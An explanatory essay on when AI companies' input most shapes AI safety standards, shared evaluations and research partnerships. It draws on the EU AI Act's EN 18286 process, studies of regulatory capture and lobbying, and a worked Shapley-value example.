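# At what stage industry input shapes AI safety standards and research agendas

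## How AI standards, shared evaluations and research partnerships are made

An AI safety standard is a document that sets out how an organisation should build, test or manage an AI system to limit the harm it can do. Committees write most of these standards, and their members include AI company employees, academics, civil servants and campaigners. Companies also help design shared tests of AI models and fund some of the university research into what makes a model safe or unsafe. People disagree about how much this involvement changes the outcome, and when. Companies might have the most influence while officials are deciding whether to have a standard, while experts are writing it, or years later, when regulators and firms apply it.

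Agenda-setting determines whether there will be a standard, test or research programme, what it will cover and which body will handle it. This stage ends when a body approves the work and its scope. Drafting then continues until the text, test or study design is adopted, and includes comment rounds and votes. Implementation is everything after adoption, and covers official recognition, guidance, timing, audits, company practice and enforcement.

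### Why a voluntary standard can bind

Technical standards are agreed requirements, definitions or test methods that anybody may choose to follow. One such standard defines the size of A4 paper. AI standards mostly cover procedure, such as what a system must log, how to check training data for bias, and who in the firm answers for a release. Ignoring a standard is not in itself illegal, but customers can write standards into contracts, auditors can certify against them, and European Union law gives firms a strong reason to use certain ones.

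Since 1985, under what Brussels calls the New Approach, EU legislators have confined product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards bodies. The AI Act of 2024 works the same way for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. The European Commission orders a standard, the standards bodies write it, and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Authorities must then presume that a system that follows this harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which lawyers call presumption of conformity. The Commission's 2025 request for AI standards restated that the presumption extends only to the requirements covered by the cited standards or parts of them.

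A provider may still comply in some other way, but it then has to show for itself that its own solution satisfies the law, and it carries the risk that a regulator disagrees. Most firms will probably prefer the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) recommends the first AI Act standard to companies on just these grounds, legal certainty and a clearer route to demonstrating conformity. (CEN and CENELEC are the two private European standards organisations that took on the Commission's order.)

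Because harmonised standards have legal effect, the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that the European Commission must subject the making of these standards to "detailed monitoring". In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission interpreted both judgments in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, and the disclosure rule does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. On this reading, the public can claim access to the finished text but not to the record of who argued for which clause, which makes it hard to trace any company's effect on the drafting.

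### One European standard, from request to citation

EN 18286 is the first standard to complete the whole standard-making process under the AI Act. It covers the quality management systems that Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have. These are the written procedures and responsibilities a firm uses to control design, testing, data, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

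The process began in May 2023, when the Commission issued a standardisation request, its formal order for standards, fourteen months before the AI Act was published in the Official Journal. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides by the responsible committee's secretariat, gives the original deadline as April 2025. The Commission replaced the request in 2025 and moved the deadline to August 2026. The request covers subjects including data, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. Before issuing such a request, the Commission consults four EU-funded organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests.

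CEN and CENELEC accepted the request and gave the work to JTC 21, the joint committee on AI they had set up in June 2021. A committee turns a request into work items, each with a title and a scope. CEN-CENELEC lists adopting international standards among JTC 21's tasks, and one for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed. The Commission ruled it out for the quality management requirements in Article 17 because its objective and its concept of risk differ from the AI Act's. (ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, whereas the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm.) JTC 21 therefore wrote a new text in its Working Group 2, on "operational aspects". It later became harder to add other subjects. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the boards above JTC 21 decided in September 2025 to register no new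 proposal without a direct link to the Commission's request until the requested standards had completed their public enquiry.

Experts in the working group propose wording, circulate it, collect comments and resolve them in meetings. The whole committee also holds internal ballots, including one in June 2025 on two of Working Group 2's drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* describes how the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) met to prepare a consolidated set of comments for that ballot, which the group then had to resolve along with many others. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials had reviewed all the existing drafts and found fault with their level of detail, their scope and how the standards fitted together.

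The public enquiry came next. It opened on 30 October 2025, according to CEN's *prEN 18286*, with a closing date of 22 January 2026, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Any stakeholder in a member country can comment during an enquiry without belonging to the national standards body, but must submit the comment through that body, and some countries close their own window early. Access has become easier, and CEN (2025) counted 31 national bodies (91.2%) with an online platform for comments.

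The national bodies also vote at the enquiry, and they usually hold a second, formal vote on the revised text. In October 2025 the boards made an exception for the late AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that these standards may skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, in which case comments from the enquiry are held over for the next version. The catalogue entry for EN 18286, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records that a vote on formal approval closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates adoption to 12 July. Every member body must then adopt the European text unchanged as its national standard.

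After CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard, the Commission assesses it and can refuse to cite it. The standard brings the legal benefit only once it is cited. Commission officials work from a checklist: the requirements must be consistent with the law and clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the tests must be reproducible. Annex ZA of the standard matches its clauses to the requirements of the AI Act. EN 18286 passed the assessment, and its citation took effect on 14 October 2026 through a Commission implementing decision. The European Parliament or a member state can still lodge a formal objection, after which the Commission may keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

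The process took three years and five months from the first request to citation. It missed the original deadline but was faster than the Commission's estimated average of six years, reported in EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The remaining AI standards were still in development in October 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated that month, adds that the missing standards were one reason legislators postponed the Act's high-risk rules, which now apply in two steps, in December 2027 and August 2028.

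### Who sits where, and who votes

National standards bodies appoint individual experts from companies, consultancies, universities, public authorities and non-profit groups to write the standards. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's plenary meeting in November 2025.

National standards bodies cast the votes that decide whether a European standard is adopted. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Each body relies on a mirror committee, a national group that follows the European work and decides the country's comments and vote. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the German mirror committee for EN 18286 as a committee on "foundational standards and conformity". A company can therefore argue its position both in the European working group that drafts the text and in the mirror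 committee at home.

The four organisations that the Commission consults before a request also sit in JTC 21. These Annex III organisations, named after the part of the EU regulation that provides for them, are Small Business Standards, the consumer body ANEC, the environmental coalition ECOS and ETUC. They have no vote, but they can influence standards by speaking, commenting and leading groups. Small Business Standards convenes Working Group 2, which produced EN 18286, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits ANEC with contributions from the beginning.

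Seven Commission officials attend as observers, most of them from the AI Office, the department that oversees the Act. They explain the law and warn of problems but do not vote or draft. The experts still have good reason to listen to them, because the Commission will decide at the end whether the standard counts under the Act.

### Why companies take part

The Commission defends industry's place on practical grounds. Turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes people with detailed knowledge of the technology, and many of them work for companies. For example, a committee writing logging rules without anyone who had run a large system might well require records that no such system can produce. When JTC 21 fell behind, Commission representatives blamed the delay largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Private firms are also the main users of harmonised standards.

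This argument establishes that companies should be present, but not how much they should decide, because parts of the work are not technical. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* points out that the standards bodies must also make broader discretionary choices about how to protect fundamental rights. An engineer can say how often a hiring system wrongly rejects applicants from some group, but deciding how often is too often requires a different kind of judgment, and the engineer's employer has a stake in the answer. The secrecy of the drafting adds to this concern. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

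### The international and American routes

International AI standards come from SC 42, a joint committee of the world standards bodies ISO and IEC. Its members are also national standards bodies with mirror committees, and often the same experts take part. A text passes from working draft to committee draft to draft international standard, with consultations and ballots on the way. No Commission orders the work or cites the result, so an SC 42 standard has no legal effect of its own, but it can gain one through the European process. For example, SC 42 leads the work on a standard for logging by AI systems, and JTC 21 follows it as part of its own programme. This route has limits. ISO/IEC 42001 cannot by itself satisfy Article 17, even though JTC 21 put it out to enquiry for direct adoption as a European standard.

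In the United States, a public agency wrote the AI Risk Management Framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, asked for information in July 2021, published a concept paper and two drafts for comment, and released the framework in January 2023. Companies commented alongside everyone else, but no one outside the agency had a vote, so a company that wanted a change had to persuade officials. The framework is voluntary and brings no presumption of conformity, so its effect depends on who adopts it or refers to it.

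### Shared evaluations and research partnerships

A safety evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as whether it will help a user plan a cyberattack. Some governments have set up institutes to run these tests. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the early British, American and Japanese institutes as technical bodies without regulatory powers that also do research and work on standards. An evaluation consortium brings companies, public bodies and researchers together to design or run shared tests.

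Its members first choose the hazards. This choice is already contentious, and Araujo and colleagues report criticism that the institutes specialised too narrowly and might neglect fairness and bias. The members then write the tests, choosing the prompts and deciding what counts as a failure and how to score the answers. Last, they run the tests and publish the results, which requires deciding which version of a model to test and whether to name the companies whose models did badly. At this point, outsiders need access to the models, which the companies control. Araujo and colleagues call the institutes' relationship with industry productively close, and note the concern that it could affect the institutes' impartiality.

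In an academic partnership, a company and a university agree on a topic, or the company announces a theme and researchers apply for funding. If the topic is whether chatbots give dangerous medical advice, for example, the researchers must still decide whether to compare the chatbot with a doctor or with an ordinary web search, and this choice may be the biggest influence on how safe the chatbot looks. They then carry out the study and may publish it, and others may cite it in policy papers or build it into a product. There is no ballot and usually no public enquiry, and the grant agreement, rather than a rulebook, determines what the company may see or change during the process.

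| Process | Agenda-setting | Drafting | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| European standard | Commission's request; work item and scope | Working-group text, public enquiry, national votes | Commission's assessment, citation, audits, company practice |
| Evaluation consortium | Choice of hazards | Prompts, scoring rules, definition of failure | Test runs, publication, use of the scores |
| Academic partnership | Choice of topic; funding | Study design, comparisons, measures | Carrying out the study, publication, use of the findings |

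The stages in the table can overlap. The Commission's assessment belongs to implementation because it is a step towards official recognition, but by late 2025 the Commission had confirmed that it would assess each requested standard during drafting, before the public enquiry. When the committee defers a comment to the next version, the comment moves from drafting to the next agenda. A consortium may find in a trial run that it cannot measure some hazard reliably, and drop that hazard.

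A working group can also reopen a standard's scope during drafting. In December 2025, Working Group 2 was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its risk management standard while also reviewing the standard's scope to clarify which entities it applies to. A company that gets the scope narrowed at this stage changes a decision that was supposedly settled during agenda-setting.

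## What it means for company input to matter more at one stage than another

A company participates in setting a standard when it sends experts to meetings, answers a consultation or submits its views in some other way. Anyone with the attendance list and the comments can measure participation. Influence is the difference between the actual outcome and what the outcome would have been without the company's input. It is much harder to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without that input.

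Political scientists use roughly the same idea. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences. *The Question of Interest Group Influence* (Dür and De Bièvre, 2008) treats it as control over outcomes rather than over resources or other people. A company can have a large budget and friendly relations with officials and still fail to change a rule. The second paper adds that the outcome may be either the official text or what authorities later do with it, so a company that fails to get the text it wants could still influence how it is applied.

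### Three hard cases

A firm can participate heavily in a working group and have no influence. This would be true if it sent ten experts for two years and the final text was exactly what it would have been without them. Something close to this happens in practice. Dür and De Bièvre studied environmental, labour and development groups that had gained a place in EU trade policy-making. They expected that inclusion would not bring influence, and their survey and two case studies largely supported this. A large American project on 98 policy issues, which Dür summarises, found that a group's financial resources were also a weak predictor of its success.

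The comparison has to be with what would have happened without the experts, though, not with the previous draft. If a rival was pushing for a clause that would have shut the firm's product out of the market, and the ten experts stopped it, the draft would stay the same from one meeting to the next even though the experts had a great deal of influence. Dür counts this kind of counteractive lobbying among the main obstacles to measuring influence.

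A firm may send nobody because the text already suits it. It may have shaped the scope before drafting began, or it may simply be lucky. The drafters may also have guessed what the firm would object to and left it out, as Dür thinks the European Commission probably does with farm lobbies when it proposes agricultural reforms. The attendance list looks the same in all three cases. When drafters anticipate objections, the firm has power over the text but there is no input to take away, so the definition of influence used here fits the case poorly. Anyone who adds up the effects of company input stage by stage will count this power as zero and understate the weight of companies.

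In the last case, a rule matches what companies wanted because their request was sound, which is not capture. Suppose companies ask a committee to limit its logging requirement to events that a system can record, and the committee agrees. The companies had no influence if the committee would have written the same clause anyway. If they changed the committee's mind by supplying a fact, they did have influence, and the public benefited from it.

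### Capture, and why agreement does not prove it

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and David Moss of the Harvard Business School reserve the word capture for something narrower. For Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, an industry has captured regulation when, by its own intent and action, it consistently or repeatedly steers the rules or their application away from the public interest and towards its own. They ask anyone who alleges capture to do the following:

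- state a model of the public interest that is clear enough for others to show it wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry acted, with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Accusers very often skip the last step. Carpenter and Moss give the example of US workplace limits on cotton dust. The economist Kip Viscusi observed that large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. That may be right, but the rule could also have survived because American institutions make any policy hard to change, or because the public supported it. Evidence of intent alone is not enough either. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to keep the new Interstate Commerce Commission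 and use it, and scholars have quoted his letter ever since as proof of early capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter shows what an interested observer predicted, and is no direct evidence of what the commission did.

In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), his own chapter of the book, Carpenter writes that generations of researchers have found that regulators' decisions correlate with the wishes of the regulated industry, but few have shown that the correlation reflects capture. Regulators may be representing the industry as they would any other affected group. They may be giving reasonable weight to some feature of the firms. Or the public and the industry may want the same thing. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that a match between an American AI rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture.

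This strict standard of proof will miss some real cases because industry rarely documents its efforts to influence rules. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think false accusations of capture are currently the more common error. They also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, special interests make a regulation worse than it could be, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under corrosive capture, the industry gets rules weakened or enforcement relaxed. Critics of AI companies mostly fear corrosive capture, and it makes the usual remedy of legislating less doubtful. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, for instance, treats the likelihood that large technology firms will shape the rules meant to constrain them as one reason for this remedy, but it would give the firms what they wanted if they were trying to get fewer rules in the first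 place.

Capture requires a repeated pattern, so the history of a single standard can hardly establish it. A comparison across stages has to look at influence instead, which can be present in a single decision.

### What "matters most" could mean

Suppose a rule's strictness runs from 0 to 10 and would be 10 without any company input. The numbers below are invented.

| Stages with company input | Strictness of the rule in practice |
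|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Agenda-setting only | 5 |
| Drafting only | 7 |
| Implementation only | 8 |
| Agenda-setting and drafting | 4 |
| Agenda-setting and implementation | 4 |
| Drafting and implementation | 3 |
| All three | 2 |

A company that can take part in only one stage should choose agenda-setting. Input at that stage lowers strictness by 5, compared with 3 for drafting and 2 for implementation.

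A government faces a different problem when companies are already active at every stage and strictness is 2. Keeping companies out of agenda-setting raises strictness to 3, while keeping them out of either drafting or implementation raises it to 4. By this test, company input matters least at the agenda-setting stage.

A third method uses the Shapley value to divide the whole fall of 8 in strictness among the stages. It adds company input one stage at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and averages how far strictness falls when each stage is added. Agenda input lowers strictness by 5 in the two orders where it enters first, by 3 when it follows drafting alone, by 4 when it follows implementation alone, and by 1 in the two orders where it enters last. Its share of the fall is the average of these six numbers, 19/6, or about 3.17.

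| Stage | Fall when acting alone | Gain when removed from the full set | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 5 | 1 | 3.17 |
| Drafting | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Implementation | 2 | 2 | 2.17 |

The ranking flips because vague wording and lenient use reinforce each other. Separately they lower strictness by 3 and 2, but together they lower it by 7 rather than 5. For example, a demanding auditor can still interpret a clause that asks for "appropriate testing" strictly, and a lenient auditor has little room for generosity when a clause lists the tests and the pass marks. But a lenient auditor applying the vague clause may accept a one-page memo.

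By contrast, the effect of agenda input overlaps with the effects of input at other stages. Narrowing the scope alone removes 5 points and vague wording alone removes 3, but together they remove only 6, because vague wording cannot weaken requirements that the scope already excludes. When companies already have both vague wording and lenient use, narrowing the scope removes only one more point.

The Shapley value averages over every order of the stages, including orders that never happen, in which implementation comes before the agenda. Following the calendar instead would assign a fall of 5 points to agenda-setting, 1 to drafting and 2 to implementation. That is legitimate, but it gives agenda-setting all of the overlap only because it comes first, whereas the Shapley value splits the overlap. Neither method is enough for a reformer to decide which stages to protect. A reformer who can protect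 two stages gains 6 points by choosing agenda-setting and drafting, 5 with agenda-setting and implementation, and only 3 with drafting and implementation. Agenda-setting is therefore in the best pair, even though it is the least useful stage to protect on its own.

If the effects of the stages added up, all these measures would agree and "most" would have one meaning. Whether they add up is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs from one process to another. A stricter standard also doesn't necessarily serve the public better, since part of a fall in strictness from 10 to 2 might be the removal of requirements that nobody could have met.

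### How researchers measure influence, and which stages they miss

Filling in even one row of such a table requires knowing what companies changed. One method is to compare what each group said it wanted with what it got. Dür did this for 19 aspects of the EU's position in the Doha round of world trade talks, and treated a match with business demands on many of them as a sign of business influence. The method can detect influence even when all the lobbying is secret, because influence has to show up in the outcome. But it is open to Carpenter's objection, since a group may get what it wanted for reasons that have nothing to do with the group. Stated demands are also unreliable. Dür and De Bièvre note that negotiators exaggerate them, so a company that appears to have lost may be satisfied with the result. Another may lose on 80% of the issues but win on the 20% it cares about.

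How well a company did also depends on what would have happened without an agreement. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of success differ depending on whether researchers account for this fallback. Suppose a company wants a rule with a strictness of 2 and the committee settles on 5. The company did well if an old rule of 9 would otherwise have stayed in force, but badly if there would otherwise have been no rule at all.

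Researchers who compare wishes with outcomes tend to miss agenda-setting, because they usually start from a list of proposals. Dür points out that the Commission's database of proposals leaves out any initiative that lobbyists blocked before the Commission decided on it, though blocking it might be their greatest success. Researchers also miss implementation if they take the adopted text as the outcome.

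Another method compares drafts. Dür describes a study of 15 Commission proposals by Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz, who measured how far a group's wish lay from the lead ministry's initial position, how far it lay from the final national position, and the difference between the two distances. As a formula:

influence = |wish − first position| − |wish − final position|

In the invented rule, companies are active at every stage and want a strictness of 2. The first draft has a strictness of 5 and the adopted text has 4, so the formula gives 3 − 2 = 1. But company input lowered strictness by 8 points in total, with five lost before anybody wrote a draft, one between the draft and adoption, and two after adoption. Studies of contacts with officials before a proposal can measure part of the effect that comes before the draft.

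Comparing drafts can miss company influence even at the drafting stage. If a company prevents a clause from becoming stricter, the text does not change and the formula gives zero. For European standards, researchers may be unable to get the drafts. Official replies to comments are a poor substitute. In a count cited by Tran and colleagues, about two-thirds of American agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

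In the third method, process-tracing, the researcher follows a decision through documents and interviews to establish what a group wanted, whom it met, how officials responded and whether the result reflects the request. Maria Green Cowles used it to argue that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of company heads, helped bring about the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that launched the single market. Dür reports that Cowles relied on the group's access to decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing. Process-tracing is the only one of these methods that can show directly at which stage something changed.

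Tracing influence through the record depends on people leaving evidence of what they did and describing it truthfully. Lobbyists like to claim an impact, officials like to deny one, and both may misremember. Where the record has a gap, a researcher may wrongly conclude that nothing happened. The gaps are likely to be widest at the start of the process, when people talk informally before any file exists, and at the end, when thousands of firms and auditors each make small implementation decisions that no central record brings together. Researchers also disagree about what counts as influence. In one case that Dür discusses, an oil companies' forum avoided the European pollution compensation fund it opposed and got decisions moved to the international level. The researcher who studied the case still judged the forum not particularly influential, because its influence had "only touched upon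 technical questions". By that reasoning, almost nobody could influence a technical standard. Dür's view, that a group which achieves its aims should count as influential, is more useful here, provided that the group's own actions brought the result about.

Dür suggests combining methods, since process-tracing is likely to underestimate influence and comparing wishes with outcomes is likely to overestimate it. This is sensible, although there is no agreed way to reconcile the two methods when their results differ. Combining them also helps identify the stage at which company input mattered more, but only if researchers examine more than the adopted text.

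### What 17 experts said about AI companies

Researchers can also ask experts who has influence. This is simpler, and the experts can take every channel into account, but they report only their perceptions. Dür warns that they may repeat accepted beliefs, such as that big companies are powerful, or the findings of earlier studies. The perceptions of the people involved are no more reliable. In EU trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complain of the other's influence.

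The best-known study of this kind on AI is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). It draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with experts from government, research and civil society about American policy on general-purpose AI (systems with many possible uses). Experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, advocacy (including lobbying and private meetings) in 13, and academic capture (influence over researchers who in turn influence policymakers) in 10. Information management (the selective release or withholding of facts) came up in 9, and the high status of technology executives and the capture of news media in 7 each. Only one interviewee mentioned procedural obstruction, suggesting that some companies might be deliberately delaying AI standards bodies' work.

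The figure of 15 out of 17 is not strong support for the agenda stage, mainly because Wei and colleagues use "agenda-setting" in a different sense. They include emphasising certain data, setting priorities in a discussion and framing a problem in industry's favour, all of which a company can do at any point. Some of their examples would count as drafting here, such as companies choosing the metrics for safety or steering a debate into engineering detail, where they know more than anybody else. Others belong to the agenda stage. One interviewee worried that companies in effect set the agenda for regulation when they publish their own safety practices, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy.

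The count also shows how many interviews brought up a channel, not how much that channel changes. The interviewers gave people a list of channels and invited them to pick those that companies were using or were likely to use. They did not choose the experts at random, and they approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Not approaching these employees may have made the interviews franker, but it left out the people who know what companies asked for and what they got.

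Wei and colleagues observe that no rules for general-purpose AI were yet in force in the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU, so interviewees had little implementation to discuss. They think this probably explains why interviewees spoke less about enforcement. The study also does not show that companies had captured policy. Most interviewees thought that American policy did not yet reflect capture. Interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation, which suggests how hard it would be to agree on the model of the public interest that Carpenter and Moss require.

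A newer study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, looked for signs of corporate influence in news coverage. It identified 27 established patterns in articles about large international AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Journalists cover summits, but few report on how working groups revise individual clauses, so a study based on their articles will probably find more influence on the public argument than on the drafting.

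One person in the 2024 interviews, a policy executive at a European think tank, did compare stages directly. The executive called the time before a legislative draft exists "potentially the most important", because it fixes what the draft will look like, and thought the most powerful companies could be more involved at that point. The argument is plausible and comes from someone who follows the process closely, but the executive was talking about legislation, before any harmonised standard under the AI Act was in use.

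## Deciding what will be standardised, and by whom

Agenda-setting ends when a standards body approves a project and its scope, and some ideas never get that far. A committee might vote down a proposal for a standard on working conditions for people who label AI training data, or nobody might propose one because everyone who cares about the subject expects to lose.

In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out that people exercise power when they use prevailing values, institutions and procedures to confine public debate to issues that are safe for them. They later called this nondecision-making. Many of their colleagues measured power by who won open disputes, which misses the ideas that nobody proposes. An AI company with this kind of power would never have to argue against a standard on data labelling, because nobody would propose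 one.

Nondecisions are hard to study. Geoffrey Debnam objected in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that the concept mixes issues somebody covertly suppressed with issues that stay off the agenda because of a general bias in the system, and that it gives researchers little practical help. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to measure company influence. The labelling standard would be missing whether a company had talked the committee's chair out of proposing it or no committee member had ever thought about data labellers, but only in the first case would a company necessarily have had influence.

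### Why the earliest decisions might matter most

The argument that agenda-setting is the decisive stage runs as follows:

1. Early choices limit later ones.
2. Fewer outsiders take part in the early choices, and they leave less of a record.
3. Companies are already there.
4. Company input therefore changes the outcome most at the agenda-setting stage.

Leaving a subject out at this stage is nearly final, because a working group will not normally write clauses on something outside its scope. Including a subject limits later choices much less. For example, the Commission asked for a standard on human oversight, and a committee could require a trained person with the authority to stop the system, or little more than a stop button and a line in the manual. A company that wants no rule therefore has more to gain from agenda-setting than one that wants a particular rule.

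American law makes it harder for federal agencies to undo early choices. An agency usually publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and then issues a final rule, and courts often criticise final rules that go beyond the scope of the proposal. An agency that changes its proposal too much may have to take comments again, so it has good reason to settle things before publishing the proposal. Standards committees have more freedom. JTC 21, for example, was still reviewing the scope of its risk management standard well into the drafting.

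In the United States, outsiders are often missing at the start of the process. Once an agency has published a proposal, anyone can comment, and some departments put a summary of any later private conversation in the public file. No similar requirement applies before the proposal. In Europe, the start is probably the more public part. Journalists and campaigners closely followed the years of negotiation over the AI Act between Parliament and the member states. JTC 21's drafts and minutes are closed to the public, so a company that wanted to avoid public attention would do better to wait until the standards are being drafted.

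Early presence also does not show that companies have the most influence at that stage, since they may ask only for what officials already intend to do, or may gain more from a later stage. Establishing when they have the most influence would require measuring how much difference company input made at each stage of the same process. The best studies do this only in part, and all are from outside AI.

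### Ninety rules on toxic air pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept unusually full records while it wrote limits on toxic emissions from industries such as boat building and coke making. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied 90 of these rules, nearly all of them. Law students used the index of each rule's file to code every letter, call and meeting by date and type of group involved.

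| Average per rule | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
| Comments on the proposal | 35 | 2.4 |

On these averages, industry outnumbered public interest groups by about 120 to 1 before the proposal and by about 15 to 1 afterwards. The informal contacts are only half of industry's early correspondence, as another 86 communications per rule came from the EPA's formal requests for information. State regulators had nine contacts per rule before the proposal.

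The EPA wanted companies involved early. One official explained that without them the agency would write ridiculous rules, since "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating." Companies also saw an opportunity to shape the rules at this stage. Wagner and colleagues quote a corporate official who spent nine months leading work on a 300-page draft regulation, with technical data, and gave it to the EPA before the agency had really started. The official said it "had a tremendous impact."

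Apart from such testimony, the evidence from before the proposal measures only participation. Wagner and colleagues could not measure influence then because companies were often involved before there was any draft, which left no earlier text to compare with the proposal. They could measure it for the comment period, when commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule and the EPA made changes on 13 of them. Of the significant changes, 83% weakened the rule, and rules that drew more industry comments tended to have more weakening changes (a correlation of 0.56). The study's direct evidence of influence therefore comes from the comment period, although people mostly cite it for the earlier stage.

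Even this evidence is rough, because the coders assumed that weakening changes came from industry, could not reliably tell large changes from small ones, and often disagreed about how to classify a change. Wagner and colleagues also say the EPA may have proposed very strict rules because it expected to weaken them later, in which case the 83% would overstate the comments' effect.

These early contacts are also unlikely to have been about the agenda, because Congress had already ordered the EPA to regulate toxic emissions industry by industry, with deadlines, which left mostly drafting. Environmental groups probably did the most to keep the work moving. The EPA issued 66 of the 90 rules under court orders that followed lawsuits over missed deadlines, and environmental groups bring nearly all such suits. But they took little part in writing the rules. Wagner and colleagues suspect that the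 lawsuits may even have backfired, because an agency in a hurry depends more on the companies for information.

The EPA also revised 63 of the 90 rules after adopting them, on average five times each, and made most of these revisions without asking for public comment. About 13% of the revisions were stays, exemptions or similar measures, which seem from their titles to have favoured industry. Roughly a fifth of the rules led to petitions or lawsuits.

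### Private conversations about transport rules

*The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2012), by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee, comes closer to measuring influence before a proposal exists. It covers 19 rules from seven US transport agencies. Each rule began with an advance notice, in which an agency says how it might regulate something and asks for comments before proposing anything. Yackee could therefore compare an early text with a later one, whereas the air-pollution study had no early text.

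Yackee's coders recorded whether the role of government grew, shrank or stayed the same between the advance notice and the proposal (or the agency's decision to withdraw the idea). They coded what each commenter wanted on the same scale, and counted a success when the two matched. Her team then telephoned the commenters and asked whether they had also been in touch with officials outside the written comments. Of the 126 who answered, 49 had. The model predicted a 0.58 chance of success for a commenter without private contact and 0.82 for one with it. The difference remained when Yackee controlled for other lobbying tactics and for the rule's importance and complexity.

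Private contact seemed to help most in blocking rules. It raised the predicted chance of success by 41 percentage points among the seven rules that agencies withdrew, compared with 18 points among the 12 they completed. This fits the idea that, of the early choices, leaving something out is the hardest to reverse. But the estimate for withdrawn rules is based on only 41 respondents, and Yackee calls it suggestive.

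The study gives much less support to the claim that companies dominate early on. Businesses and trade associations accounted for 31% of those with private contacts. Government bodies, mostly state transport departments, accounted for 39%, and everyone else for the rest. Asked to rate their own effect on the rule from 1 to 5, business respondents gave the lowest average, 1.8, against 2.8 for government respondents. (Companies may of course prefer to sound modest about this.)

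The link between private contact and success may not be causal, because officials may talk most freely to people they already agree with. The three-point scale also records the direction of a change but not its size, so a commenter who wanted a rule scrapped and saw one minor duty removed would count as successful. And the sample is unusual. American agencies issued about one advance notice for every ten final rules between 1995 and 2006, and they may use these notices when they particularly want outside views.

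Yackee asks whether the most important decisions come before the proposal, but says her findings cannot settle this. Her later work gives a reason to keep the question open. The White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews many rules before agencies issue them. Haeder and Yackee (2015) argue in *Influence and the Administrative Process* that lobbying can also change rules during this review, especially when the groups involved agree.

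### When companies lobby accounting standard-setters

Accounting is in some ways a closer parallel to AI standards than pollution is. Expert bodies, several of them private, write the rules for company accounts, and the companies that must follow the rules lobby the experts. In a paper on British and American standard-setters, Sutton (1984) explained this lobbying with an economic theory that Anthony Downs had developed for voting. A firm lobbies if

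p × B > C

where p is the chance that lobbying changes the standard, B is what the change is worth to the firm, and C is the cost of lobbying. Suppose a new rule would cost a bank £10 million and a lobbying campaign costs £100,000. The campaign is worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of stopping the rule. An investor who would gain £50 from the same rule will not write a letter.

The theory predicts that large firms will lobby more than investors. It also predicts that firms will start early, because p is higher while the standard-setters are still deciding. Once the standard-setters publish a draft, they would have to change their position publicly.

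Later research supports parts of this. Weiss's doctoral thesis studied the European Financial Reporting Advisory Group, which represents European interests to the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). Weiss found through interviews that the group influences the IASB's decisions long before the IASB officially asks for comments. This is good evidence that early access matters, but it provides little evidence about individual companies because the group is an advisory body.

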